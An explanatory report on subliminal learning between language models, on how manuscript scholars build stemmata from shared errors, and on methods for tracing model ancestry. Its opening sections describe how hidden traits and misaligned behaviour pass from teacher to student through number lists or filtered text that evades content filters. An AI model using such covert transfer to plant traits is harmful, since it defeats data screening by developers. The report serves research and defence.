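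A reader can learn nothing from a single number list that is 1% more probable under an owl prompt, but 10,000 such lists are together about $10^{43}$ times more probable, and a student with the same internal links can use that evidence. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an example's gap was only weakly correlated with the immediate effect of training on it (0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 steps, groups of examples with larger gaps moved the student further towards the trait, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Part of this increase comes from comparing ten group averages instead of a thousand individual examples, since averaging reduces noise. In a more direct test, penalising movement along the trait direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the student's main task.

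*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) is also consistent with the need for many weak clues. It describes tens of thousands of examples as typical for these demonstrations and models the student's task as recovering a vector from noisy evidence.

Hadley and Gultepe asked why the links between animals and numbers exist. Some could be meaningful; a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Others could be accidents of the model's weights. To tell these apart, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but create more accidental ones. Transfer from teacher to student became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. They acknowledge that this does not prove that accidental links are the only cause.

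One of Hadley and Gultepe's findings conflicts with the steering account. Students of teachers biased by a steering vector showed a clear trace of that vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even though they acquired the preference at least as strongly. The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe looked for a vector derived from requests to talk about the preferred animal, while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the system prompt itself. This difference doesn't explain the whole conflict, because Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from prompted teachers.

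These explanations are mostly answers to different questions, so several could be true at once. If a model's weights accidentally linked a bias to certain digits, the bias would change a few of the digits in its output, and a student with the same links would slowly move towards the bias as it learned those digits. It is less certain whether that movement amounts to a single vector.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

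Most experiments on open models do not train all the weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, and their rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction has. A rank of 1 allows only one direction. The size of the correction is set by $\alpha$. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on LoRA. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell again at high ranks. When they trained all the weights, transfer disappeared.

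They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. The following figures give the share of answers that named the wolf after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher:

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | Same | 1.0% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Same | 61.0% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
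| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The preference was strong only when the student was tested with the prompt it had trained with. Switching on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. A trait this sensitive to a few words would appear unreliably when prompts vary, but many deployed models run with a fixed prompt. In some of these experiments, the formatting tokens that mark conversation turns were enough to trigger it.

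Blank and colleagues also found transfer only with low-rank training, but they regard the low rank as part of the mechanism. A steering vector is a single direction, which a low-rank correction can easily express. A student with more freedom can learn the digits in some other way, without changing its animal preferences. One of Nief and colleagues' own results fits this view. Below rank 64, the strongest direction in the correction alone reproduced most of the effect.

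In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) challenged the data behind the dispute. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but low ranks need larger steps in this set-up. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the rise at low ranks disappeared and transfer fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully trained one 3%.

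Full training did transfer the preference when it used 500,000 different examples. Repeating 10,000 examples for 40 passes did not have the same effect. Penalising large weights also strengthened transfer at rank 256. The researchers argue that low rank is one form of regularisation, which means anything that pushes a model towards simpler solutions. Memorising every list becomes harder as lists are added, and at some point adopting the teacher's preference is the simpler way to predict them.

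The main comparisons use whichever learning rate produced the most transfer, excluding students that had become incoherent. The results therefore show how much transfer can occur, and a developer who tunes for performance on the intended task might see less. Even so, the effect also occurs without low-rank training.

Other results point the same way:

- *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports students of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, trained on 100,000 number sequences. On average the training multiplied the probability of answers showing the trait by about 48 at rank 8 and by about 31 at rank 256.
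- According to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI research agents also found the rise and fall with rank, but restored the cat preference at rank 128 by training only the model's first 14 layers.

Researchers also disagreed about the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's step separately. Nief and colleagues observed transfer without one, and so did Feng and colleagues when they had enough different examples.

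The amount of data matters for real chains of models because developers often have plenty. DeepSeek trained its small Qwen student on 800,000 examples, more than Feng and colleagues needed for full training. But the teacher had a different base model from the student, and that difference probably did more to prevent this kind of transfer than the training method could.

### A reproduction in open models

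In September 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the animal experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They could not use the GPT-4.1 models behind the original's strongest results, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for them. Cloud and colleagues' own tests on Qwen had given less consistent results. Zur and colleagues count successes for seven of 18 animals, while Nief and colleagues list only four.

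The reproduction confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and found it weaker in Gemma3-4B. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than those for animals. After training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that loved them.

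Van der Weijden and colleagues also replaced the numbers with chess moves, which generally transferred the preferences more weakly. Many of the moves were illegal, and this noise may have contributed to the weaker transfer. Lists of one-digit numbers transferred the preferences more strongly than lists of three-digit numbers for nearly every animal, perhaps because the signal is concentrated in fewer tokens. The researchers had expected the opposite, since one-digit numbers leave less room for a signal.

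A simple classifier trained to tell the teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Zur and colleagues found differences in how often numbers appeared across whole datasets. Both results can hold because a difference too small to identify one list can still be obvious over thousands of lists.

The training changed other behavior besides preferences. Qwen normally declined to answer 20 to 25% of questions about politicians, but declined less often after training. On the animal questions, the share of valid answers fell from about 99% to 50%, because many replies showed the trait in a form the question had not asked for.

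A third model, Mistral's Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect with any trait or task. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability may be avoidable if researchers can identify what makes Ministral different. But they trained every student at rank 8 on 10,000 examples with a single learning rate, and Feng and colleagues showed that such choices can hide the effect. In Llama 3.1, for example, Nief and colleagues saw no transfer, but Hadley and Gultepe searched for suitable training settings and got students that named the target animal almost every time.

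### Ordinary language can cross between models

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that hidden traits can pass even to models with a different architecture when the training data is ordinary language. They start with an existing preference dataset, in which each question has a better and a worse answer, and use a teacher model only to select the pairs that best fit a given trait. They then remove any selected pairs that mention the trait and train a student on the rest.

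Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, set out the theory behind this. It assumes that a language model's log-probabilities have a simple form:

$$\log P(r\mid p,s)\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

The vector $\phi(s)$ represents the system prompt, and $\psi(p,r)$ represents the question and answer. A trait is a direction, the difference between $\phi$ with the trait's prompt and $\phi$ without one. An ordinary answer about cooking may point very slightly in the owl direction. If thousands of selected examples point that way, training on them moves the student in the same direction, much as in Liu and colleagues' account. In one test, the trait was answering in another language, but the selected examples were all in English.

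Transfer between different models requires the further assumption that they have roughly the same $\psi$. This is plausible for ordinary language, because the models learned it from much the same text. It is much less plausible for lists of random numbers if the links between numbers and animals are accidents of one model's weights. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that transfer through numbers between Qwen, Llama and Gemma stayed weak even when they chose the examples in which the student could best recognise the trait. Feng and colleagues found some transfer through numbers between base models, but it was also weak.

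Traits may also pass between model families in ordinary language because text that looks clean still contains traces of them. In an experiment reviewed by Feng and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model with a favourite country or religion answer everyday instructions. They used rules and a model judge to remove every answer that seemed to refer to the favourite, but students from other families still picked up the preference. Later studies found faint traces of it in the remaining answers, which people and models could often identify by reading them. At least some of what passes between families is therefore meaning that the filter missed.

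*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for the system prompt that best explains a dataset produced by Aden-Ali and colleagues' selection method. The recovered prompts reflected the hidden trait, even when the student was a different model from the one that had selected the data.

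## How manuscript scholars reconstruct copying from shared errors

Researchers who study distillation usually know which model learned from which, because they ran the training themselves. Manuscript scholars rarely have a record of which copy was made from which, and the author's own manuscript has nearly always been lost. They work from the surviving copies, or witnesses, which can differ from one another in thousands of places. From these differences they infer a family tree of the copies, called a stemma, and use it to work back towards what the author wrote.

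The usual method is named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German classicist. According to *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), he contributed little to its main ideas, which many scholars developed over more than a century. Gaston Paris, a French medievalist, set out the central principle in 1872, and the German classicist Paul Maas turned the method into a short, almost algorithmic set of rules in 1927.

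### Errors that join and errors that separate

The central principle is that only shared innovations prove that two manuscripts are related. An innovation is any departure from the original wording, and scholars often call it an error even if the scribe made it on purpose. Two manuscripts with the same odd mistake probably inherited it from a common ancestor, but sharing the author's wording proves nothing about their relationship, because any careful scribe would have kept it. *Stemma* (2026) borrows this reasoning in its method for tracing the origins of language models.

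An indicative error must be one that scribes are unlikely to make independently and unlikely to correct. Two scribes can easily skip the same name in a list of similar names, so a shared omission of that kind may be a coincidence. Language models are also prone to making the same error independently. Some later scribes will have corrected a glaring grammatical error, so a manuscript without it may still descend from one that had it.

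Maas distinguished two uses of such errors. A conjunctive error is evidence that witnesses are related, because they share it and their scribes are unlikely to have made it independently. A separative error is one that no scribe could have repaired by guesswork, so a witness without it cannot descend from a witness that has it.

Roelli's handbook illustrates the method with Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts called S, V and L. S is the oldest, but near the end it has a garbled phrase where V and L have good Latin, so neither descends from S. In chapter 10, S has *ac talibus* ("and such"), which fits the sentence, while V and L have *actibus* ("deeds"), which does not. Two scribes are unlikely to have misread the phrase in the same way, so V and L share a lost ancestor. V and L also have the common word *nimium* ("too much") in place of the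 rare *mimum* ("mime"), but two scribes could easily have made that substitution independently.

All three manuscripts have *fama* or *famam* ("fame") where Seneca must have written *Fabam* ("bean"), part of the name of a vulgar farce. The handbook takes this as proof that the three share an ancestor that already had the mistake. But scribes could have independently replaced the unfamiliar word with a familiar one. A gap between chapters 7 and 8 is better evidence, because all three manuscripts seem to lack the same large piece of text there. Scholars call the latest common ancestor of all the surviving witnesses the archetype. This archetype was already damaged, so it was not Seneca's own manuscript, and comparing the witnesses cannot recover the missing passage.

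### Which copies to discard

A copy whose source survives does not help editors reconstruct the original. If a scribe copied B from A, and A still exists, then that scribe introduced every difference between them, so editors discard B. The Italian scholar Politian was already applying this principle in the fifteenth century.

The stemma also determines how much weight the remaining witnesses carry. Where V and L agree against S, they count as one witness because they represent only their lost ancestor, so the editor must choose between its reading and that of S. Where V alone differs, the editor can dismiss its reading, because L and S are unlikely to agree unless the ancestor of V and L had the same reading as S.

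If three independent branches descend from the archetype, agreement between two of them usually settles what it contained. With only two branches, editors must rely on their own judgement whenever the branches disagree.

### A small case

*Testing stemmata against the evidence* (Jurczak, 2026) turns this reasoning into an exact calculation. At each place where the text varies, the witnesses that share a reading are treated as a possible family. A family's support is the number of places where that same group shares a reading. Some possible families contradict each other, so the calculation finds the best-supported set without contradictions.

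Two families contradict each other, or cross, when some witnesses belong to both, some only to the first, some only to the second and some to neither. Jurczak demonstrates the method on six witnesses, A to F, and finds that the best set consists of the families AB, ABC and DE. The same set wins with these invented counts:

| Proposed family | Supporting places | Crosses |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 4 | ABC, DE, BC |
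| ABC | 3 | CD |
| DE | 3 | CD |
| AB | 2 | BC |
| BC | 1 | AB, CD |

The groups ABC and CD cross because C is in both, A and B are only in ABC, D is only in CD, and E and F are in neither. AB and ABC don't cross because every member of AB is also in ABC.

Let $w_i$ be the support of family $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the stemma keeps that family and 0 if not. The task is to

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i w_i\,y_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i+y_j\le 1\ \text{ for every crossing pair } i,j$$

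CD has more support than any other family, but it conflicts with both ABC and DE. The best set that includes CD is CD and AB, with a total support of 6, while AB, ABC and DE have a total of 8. Peter Buneman proved that any set of families in which no two cross fits exactly one tree. In the tree for AB, ABC and DE, A and B are closest to each other, C joins them, D and E form a pair, and F belongs to no group.

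The calculation always finds the best-supported tree, but that tree may not be the true one. It gives a trivial spelling difference the same weight as a missing paragraph, and it treats every place as independent, although rewriting one sentence can produce several variants at once. The tree also doesn't explain the four places that support CD, which could be coincidences or the result of D's scribe consulting C.

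### Where the root comes from

The tree in this example has no direction. At the three places that support ABC, witnesses A, B and C have one reading, and D, E and F have another. If the first reading is the innovation, ABC is a true family, and D, E and F kept the original. If the second is the innovation, DEF is the family. If the readings shared by AB and by DE are also innovations, the unrooted tree is the same in both cases, but the archetype has the branches ABC, DE and F in the first case and AB, C and DEF in the second.

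Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk editing the Latin Bible, turned this separation into a method in 1926. He grouped manuscripts by all their variants, without first deciding which were errors, and worked out the direction of copying afterwards. Jurczak similarly forms groups from shared readings and takes the root from a reference text that stands in for the original. Only departures from that text count as innovations.

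The *Lai de l'Ombre*, a medieval French poem in seven manuscripts, shows how much their classification depends on the reference. The manuscripts' shared readings support one unrooted tree, which pairs A with B, C with G, and D with E, and puts F next to DE. The French medievalist Joseph Bédier divided the manuscripts into two families in 1890, and Quentin later divided them into three. The two classifications put the root of this tree in different places. The only other difference is that Quentin proposed a second source for F.

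When Jurczak counted departures from Bédier's printed text, the best root lay next to AB, with 276 shared departures, compared with 258 for Bédier's root and 255 for Quentin's. But because Bédier had printed the text of A, using his edition as the reference automatically made A and B look faithful. When Jurczak used the majority reading instead, all three roots tied.

Editors usually decide which version is original by considering what the author is likely to have written. In a ninth-century life of the emperor Louis the Pious, two passages occur in only three of the manuscripts. The editor, Ernst Tremp, judged them authentic, so on his view the other manuscripts descend from a copy that left them out. If he had judged them later additions, he would have grouped the three manuscripts as a family descended from a copy that added them.

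### Bédier's objection

In 1928 Bédier reported that of 110 stemmata he had collected from editions of French texts, 105 split in two at the top. He wrote that one such tree was not strange, but so many were incredible. He suspected that editors unconsciously preferred two branches because, with three, agreement between two of them would often have settled the text.

He also thought the method was circular, because editors decide which readings are bad in order to draw the stemma, then use the stemma to decide which are good. He conceded that shared errors reliably identify the lower groups in the stemma, but obvious errors become rarer towards the top, where the choice between readings matters most. He recommended choosing one good manuscript and printing it with as few corrections as possible.

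Bédier did not always follow his own advice. His edition of the *Chanson de Roland* relied on another scholar's two-branched stemma, which he called true. The Italian scholar Gianfranco Contini replied that a critical edition is a working hypothesis, which need not be certain to be useful. Roelli's handbook accepts Bédier's warning about the upper branches but not his conclusion that editors should give up reconstruction. Kapitan (2025), in *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma in material-philological transmission*, suggests that since computers now make stemmata fairly easy to produce, scholars can use them as a starting point for studying how a text changed, even if they don't want to recover the original.

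### What the loss of manuscripts can explain

Two-branched trees could also result from the loss of manuscripts. By definition, at least two lines of descent from the archetype survive, but a third may not. Suppose scribes made three copies of a manuscript, each with an even chance of leaving surviving descendants. In three-quarters of the cases where at least two lines survive, exactly two do.

*On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) tested this idea with simulated manuscripts. Every three months, each manuscript had a small chance of being copied and a small chance of being lost. Copying stopped after 250 years, and losses continued for another 250. The study then drew the stemma that a scholar who made no mistakes would infer from the surviving manuscripts. Under the settings that best matched medieval French stories of chivalry, about 1% of manuscripts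 survived, and 60 to 64% of the stemmata had two branches at the top. Among 117 real stemmata of such stories, the share was 77% (uncertainty range 65 to 86%).

Camps and colleagues' model shows that two-branched trees should be the most common kind even if editors have no bias. The model still produces too few of them, although Camps and colleagues conclude that they have solved Bédier's paradox. Godreau, Moins and colleagues acknowledge in *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?* that models of this kind also fail to reproduce other typical features of real traditions.

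*Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022) cites later estimates that 70 to 83% of stemmata have two branches, well below Bédier's 95%. But in two series of the *Monumenta Germaniae Historica*, a large German collection of medieval texts, Jurczak counted 90 two-branched stemmata out of 94. That is far more than the 71% or so predicted for Latin texts by an earlier model of copying and loss, developed by the Hebrew scholar Michael Weitzman. However, three editors drew 70 of those 94 stemmata, so the count may mostly reflect their habits.

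Jurczak offers another explanation for two-branched trees that requires no bias. If three scribes copy the archetype of a long text independently, two of them will almost certainly make the same easy mistake somewhere. Their copies then look like a family of two. Because this false family doesn't conflict with any true one, a method that keeps every compatible family will accept it and turn three branches into two. In simulations, accepting families based on only two to five shared departures reproduced the share of two-branched trees that editors had drawn. Editors can avoid this error by requiring more agreement than chance would produce.

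### Fourteen editions checked against their own evidence

Jurczak also tested whether editors' own evidence supports the top divisions they drew. Editors record variant readings in notes called the apparatus. Jurczak considered all 71 texts in one series of the *Monumenta*, published between 1877 and 1919, and set the inclusion criteria before extracting data. Fourteen of them had an explicit top division and enough usable evidence.

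Jurczak measured how firmly the evidence supports a family by redrawing the places of variation at random 200 times, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, and finding the best tree each time. A family was stable if it appeared in at least 90% of these trees. A top division was supported if all its branches were stable families, and contradicted if a stable family with at least five supporting places crossed one of its branches. The apparatus supported four divisions, contradicted four and left six undecided.

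Even the four supported divisions were easy to support, because each sets a single manuscript against all the rest and so only one branch needed support. Still, the editors' divisions did much better than random divisions into branches of the same sizes, mainly because the editors had kept closely related manuscripts together. Among the divisions that kept all the stable families intact, the editor's choice had no more support than the others. This agrees with Bédier's view that the lower groups are secure but the top of the tree is uncertain.

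The test measures only how well each stemma fits the variants its editor chose to print. A division that the test contradicts or leaves undecided may still be correct, because the editor may have relied on evidence left out of the apparatus, such as shared gaps or the order of the letters in a collection.

A later editor's work provides a partial check on the method for one edition outside the fourteen. In 1882 Theodor Mommsen sorted the manuscripts of the *Getica*, a sixth-century history of the Goths, into three groups. Jurczak's method recovered these groups from Mommsen's apparatus but found almost no evidence for the common ancestor he had assigned to two of them. It also suggested that one manuscript, A, had mixed ancestry. Grillone's later edition, which used a manuscript Mommsen hadn't known, revised the stemma on both points. Jurczak read that edition only after obtaining these results.

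### How well the methods do when the truth is known

For most real texts, scholars can check a computed stemma only against an editor's opinion, which may have shaped the data. The apparatus of a life of St Donatus, for instance, often cites manuscripts by the editor's labels for manuscript families. Jurczak's method recovered 8 to 10 of the editor's 12 families after the labels were replaced with lists of manuscripts. Without that replacement, no method recovered more than two.

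Some researchers therefore create artificial traditions and record their history as it happens. According to the University of Zurich's *Tradition, artificial*, the scribes may copy a text in a second language, as many medieval scribes did. For the University of Helsinki's Heinrichi tradition, 17 volunteers and the organisers hand-copied an old Finnish poem about the death of Bishop Henry. The organisers withheld some copies to imitate the loss of manuscripts. Jurczak used 37 witnesses with 1,208 places of variation.

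The benchmark's score works on three manuscripts at a time. It compares which of two manuscripts is closer to the third in the true stemma and in the proposed one. A match earns one point, and a tie in only one of the two stemmata earns half a point. Even a proposal with no links at all scores slightly over 50%, so a score of 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Jurczak obtained these results:

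| Method | How it builds the tree | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour joining | Repeatedly joins witnesses by how little they differ overall | 67.9% |
| Maximum parsimony | Finds a tree that needs as few changes as possible | 81.7% |
| Compression-based | Finds a tree on which a computer can store the copies compactly, each as changes to its neighbour | 77.8–83.1% |
| Exact compatible families | Finds the best-supported set of families that do not cross | 79.1–82.3% |

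The exact method's accuracy is given as a range because twelve different trees tied for best. The method is about as accurate as parsimony, but its advantage is that it lists the readings behind each branch. The comparison is not quite even, because the compression method worked from the words themselves and the others worked from coded variants.

Neighbour joining probably scores lower because it relies on the total difference between texts, so a careless scribe who adds many mistakes of his own can obscure which text he was copying. But a method that gives extra weight to errors likely to show how copies are related scored only 68.6%. Some errors are better evidence of copying than others, but it is evidently hard for a program to identify them.

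Jurczak also replaced the manuscripts' names with neutral labels and gave the coded variants to language models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82.5% over six runs, as good as the best specialised methods, though the models could have recognised the text from its variants. Its explanations were much weaker than its trees. Of the 34 pieces of evidence it cited for its families, only 5 were both true and found in no witness outside the family.

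These scores don't measure the direction of copying. The Helsinki benchmark separately scores how well a method identifies which manuscripts are nearer the original. Neighbour joining, which doesn't try to find the root, got 58.5% on that measure, not far above the result for an empty proposal. A good grouping score is therefore no evidence that a method can tell which model was the teacher and which was the student.

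### When a copy has more than one source

A manuscript can have two parents, like the small Qwen model that learned from DeepSeek-R1. A scribe might copy one manuscript and correct the copy against another, or switch sources partway through. Maas thought such mixed ancestry had no remedy, and in 1973 the classicist Martin West called it a normal state of affairs.

A tree cannot represent mixed ancestry because it gives every copy only one parent. In the six-witness example, suppose D's scribe copied a relative of E but took four readings from C. The families DE and CD would both reflect real copying, but they overlap without either containing the other, so any tree must omit one of them. Manuscript A of the *Getica* also shares readings with overlapping groups. Among its more substantial departures from Mommsen's text, it shares 22 with the first group alone, 22 with the second alone, 34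 with the third alone and 37 with the second and third together.

A careful scribe can also remove the evidence of copying by comparing two sources and replacing the errors of each with the better readings of the other. Roelli's handbook points out that the result may look like the best witness, with an independent line back to the original, even though it derives from manuscripts that survive. Filtering one teacher model's answers against another's could hide a student model's ancestry in the same way.

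Network methods keep the conflicting groupings that a tree would discard. A split network, such as one made with Neighbor-Net, draws two conflicting groupings as a box of parallel lines, whose lengths reflect how strongly the data support each grouping. A box can result from coincidence as well as from mixed ancestry, and its lines don't show the direction of copying.

A scholar can also draw arrows from every suspected source and test whether the resulting network is possible. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (Bruynooghe, Blockeel and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that does this. The scholar supplies the known readings and a network in which a manuscript may have several parents. The program searches for readings of the lost manuscripts that would let each variant arise only once and spread along the arrows to every other copy that has it. If D has arrows from both B and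 C, a variant that began in C can reach D. Without the arrow from C, the variant might have to arise twice, and the network would fail the test. Extra arrows can only make the test easier to pass, so passing is weak evidence for a network with many of them. A correct network can also fail if two scribes happened to make the same error independently.

The coherence-based genealogical method, which Gerd Mink developed for the Greek New Testament, starts with individual readings instead of whole manuscripts. Wherever manuscripts differ, editors decide, if they can, which reading gave rise to which. A computer then compares the texts of every pair of manuscripts. Suppose P and Q agree at 900 of 1,000 places. Of the remaining 100, P has the earlier reading at 70 and Q at 20, and the editors cannot tell at 10. P counts as a potential ancestor of Q because more of the changes run from P's text to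 Q's. The 20 places where Q has the earlier reading suggest that Q also drew on another source.

For each witness, the method looks for a small group of potential ancestors that together account for its readings, so the results can show mixed ancestry. These ancestors are states of the text. The manuscript that preserves an ancestor may be younger than those that preserve its supposed descendants, since a late copy can contain an early text. Editors use the overall pattern of relationships to reconsider their earlier decisions, then run the comparison again. This can expose inconsistent judgements, but the direction of descent still depends on which readings the editors think came first.

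## Reconstructing family trees of language models

Language models are easier to study than manuscripts in two ways. An investigator can ask a model new questions, whereas a manuscript contains only the text its scribe wrote. A model's ancestors are also more likely to survive, because developers often leave old open models online. But the records of descent are poor. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) counts about 442,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) points out that naming a model's parent there is optional and that nobody verifies the parents named.

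How much an investigator can recover depends on what the developer exposes. Some models return only text, some also return probabilities, and open models come with their weights.

### Counting matching answers

The simplest approach is to give all the models the same prompts and measure how often their answers match. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, took the arithmetic from population genetics, where researchers compare two populations by how common each variant of a gene, or allele, is in each. In PhyloLM, a prompt is a gene and the different ways of continuing it are its alleles. If $P_A(a\mid g)$ is the share of model A's answers to prompt $g$ that are $a$, the similarity and distance between A and B are

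$$S=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_A(a\mid g)\,P_B(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_A(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_g\sum_a P_B(a\mid g)^2}},\qquad D=-\log S$$

Suppose there is one prompt, which A continues with "x" 75% of the time and "y" 25%, while B is evenly split. Then $S$ is 0.89 and $D$ is 0.11.

The prompts are 128 lines of mathematics or code, cut off partway, and each model continues each line 32 times. Models must differ somewhat in how they continue the lines. "May the force be with" would be useless, because every model adds "you". Since models divide words into tokens differently, Yax and colleagues compare only the first four characters of each continuation.

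Neighbour joining then turns the distances into a tree. For five descendants of the open model Mistral 7B, whose developers had disclosed their history, the tree from the mathematics prompts was correct. The tree from the code prompts had the right branches, but its root was in the wrong place, a familiar problem in reconstructing the family trees of manuscripts.

Yax and colleagues went on to 111 open and 45 closed models, and most families formed their own clusters. There were three difficulties:

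- Neighbour joining puts every model at the tip of a branch, as if all the ancestors were extinct. When Mistral 7B is in the sample, it appears beside its own descendants instead of above them.
- OPT, Pythia and Falcon, three older families from different organisations, were partly mixed together. Yax and colleagues note that some of these models had trained on versions of the same web archive, Common Crawl.
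- Chat services add hidden text to a user's prompt, so only 14 of the closed models could be compared with the open ones on equal terms.

PhyloLM groups models by all their outputs, as Quentin grouped manuscripts by all their readings, without first separating out the errors. It gives agreement on correct algebra the same weight as agreement on an unusual mistake.

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare models by the meaning of their whole answers. They put 600 questions to each model, use a second model to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compress the lists into one short vector per model. They tested this on 83 pairs of related models listed on Hugging Face and 83 random pairs. The usual measure for such a test is the AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, where 0.5 is chance. The vectors reached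 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.79 for PhyloLM's distances. Random pairs are fairly easy to tell from related ones, though, since few of them would be independent models from the same laboratory.

The vectors can also fill gaps in the records. The developers of Vicuna-7B v1.1 and Orca-2-13B say they started from Llama but don't say which version. Vicuna's vector fell among those of Llama's base versions, and Orca's fell among those of the chat versions.

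Branch lengths are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on ten mathematics examples moved its vector by 0.69, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it by only 0.80, so these distances cannot be used to count generations or measure how much training separates two models. The position of the root is also uncertain. *LLM DNA* places it at the midpoint of the tree, which is reliable only if all lineages change at about the same speed, but Qwen and Gemma appear to change faster than Llama in the same tree.

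### Models that look related without shared weights

The mixing of OPT, Pythia and Falcon raises the question of how similar models become when they share only training data. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, tested this on 32 open models with documented histories. For each of 250 prompts, they took the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near its final layer and measured how far the lists overlapped, less the overlap that mismatched prompts would give:

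| Relationship | Pairs | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models trained separately on the same data were as alike as a model and a version fine-tuned from it. The first two rows have only three pairs each, but further comparisons support the first row. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia come from different organisations and have different tokenisers, but both learned from a public collection of text called the Pile. Their final outputs had a corrected overlap of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. Two Pythia models reached 0.25 after less than 1% of their training. At that point, the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts, so the resemblance can't result simply from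 both models having learned the same facts.

The method narrowed down the ancestry of five students of DeepSeek-R1. Among 33 candidates, it ranked the documented base model first for one student and second for the other four. For the 14-billion-parameter student, it ranked first another student of DeepSeek-R1 that had started from a different base. Those two may be alike because they share a teacher, but both bases also belong to the Qwen family.

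The one success was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* gives its base as Qwen2.5-7B, but the documented base is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranked first among the candidates, which did not include the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

### Choosing the errors that matter

*Stemma*, which three computer scientists at the University of Oxford released in July 2026, applies the manuscript principle directly by comparing models only on their distinctive mistakes. To make mistakes easy to compare, the method uses multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave each source model 3,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, and rotated the four options so that each appeared once under every letter. They kept a question if the source's answer met three conditions:

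- It was stable, meaning that the model chose the same option in more than half of the four orders, whichever letter it had.
- It was robust, meaning that the option's average lead in log-probability over its nearest rival was not negative.
- It was specific, meaning that the option was wrong and an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, chose it in fewer than half of the orders.

They then ranked the remaining questions, rewarding a larger lead and, with less weight, penalizing agreement with Phi-3.5-mini. The top 40 became the source's fingerprint. A suspect model answers these questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the source's mistake.

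These conditions closely match those for an indicative error. Specificity makes coincidence unlikely, and robustness makes fine-tuning unlikely to remove the mistake. The stability check excludes answers that depend on how the question is laid out, which are more like slips of the pen than readings.

One illustration compared Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version and an unrelated model. On 40 random questions, the instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as Qwen2.5-7B 32 times, and the unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version agreed 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times, the number expected from guessing.

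The main test used 56 public models in seven families and 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. The AUC was 0.967. When the researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs would trigger a false alarm, the method detected 87.8% of the related ones. They also measured how much each stage of selection contributed:

| Questions in the fingerprint | AUC | Related pairs detected at 1% false alarms |
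|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Only those the source got wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Also stable, robust and specific | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| The 40 highest-ranked of these | 0.967 | 87.8% |

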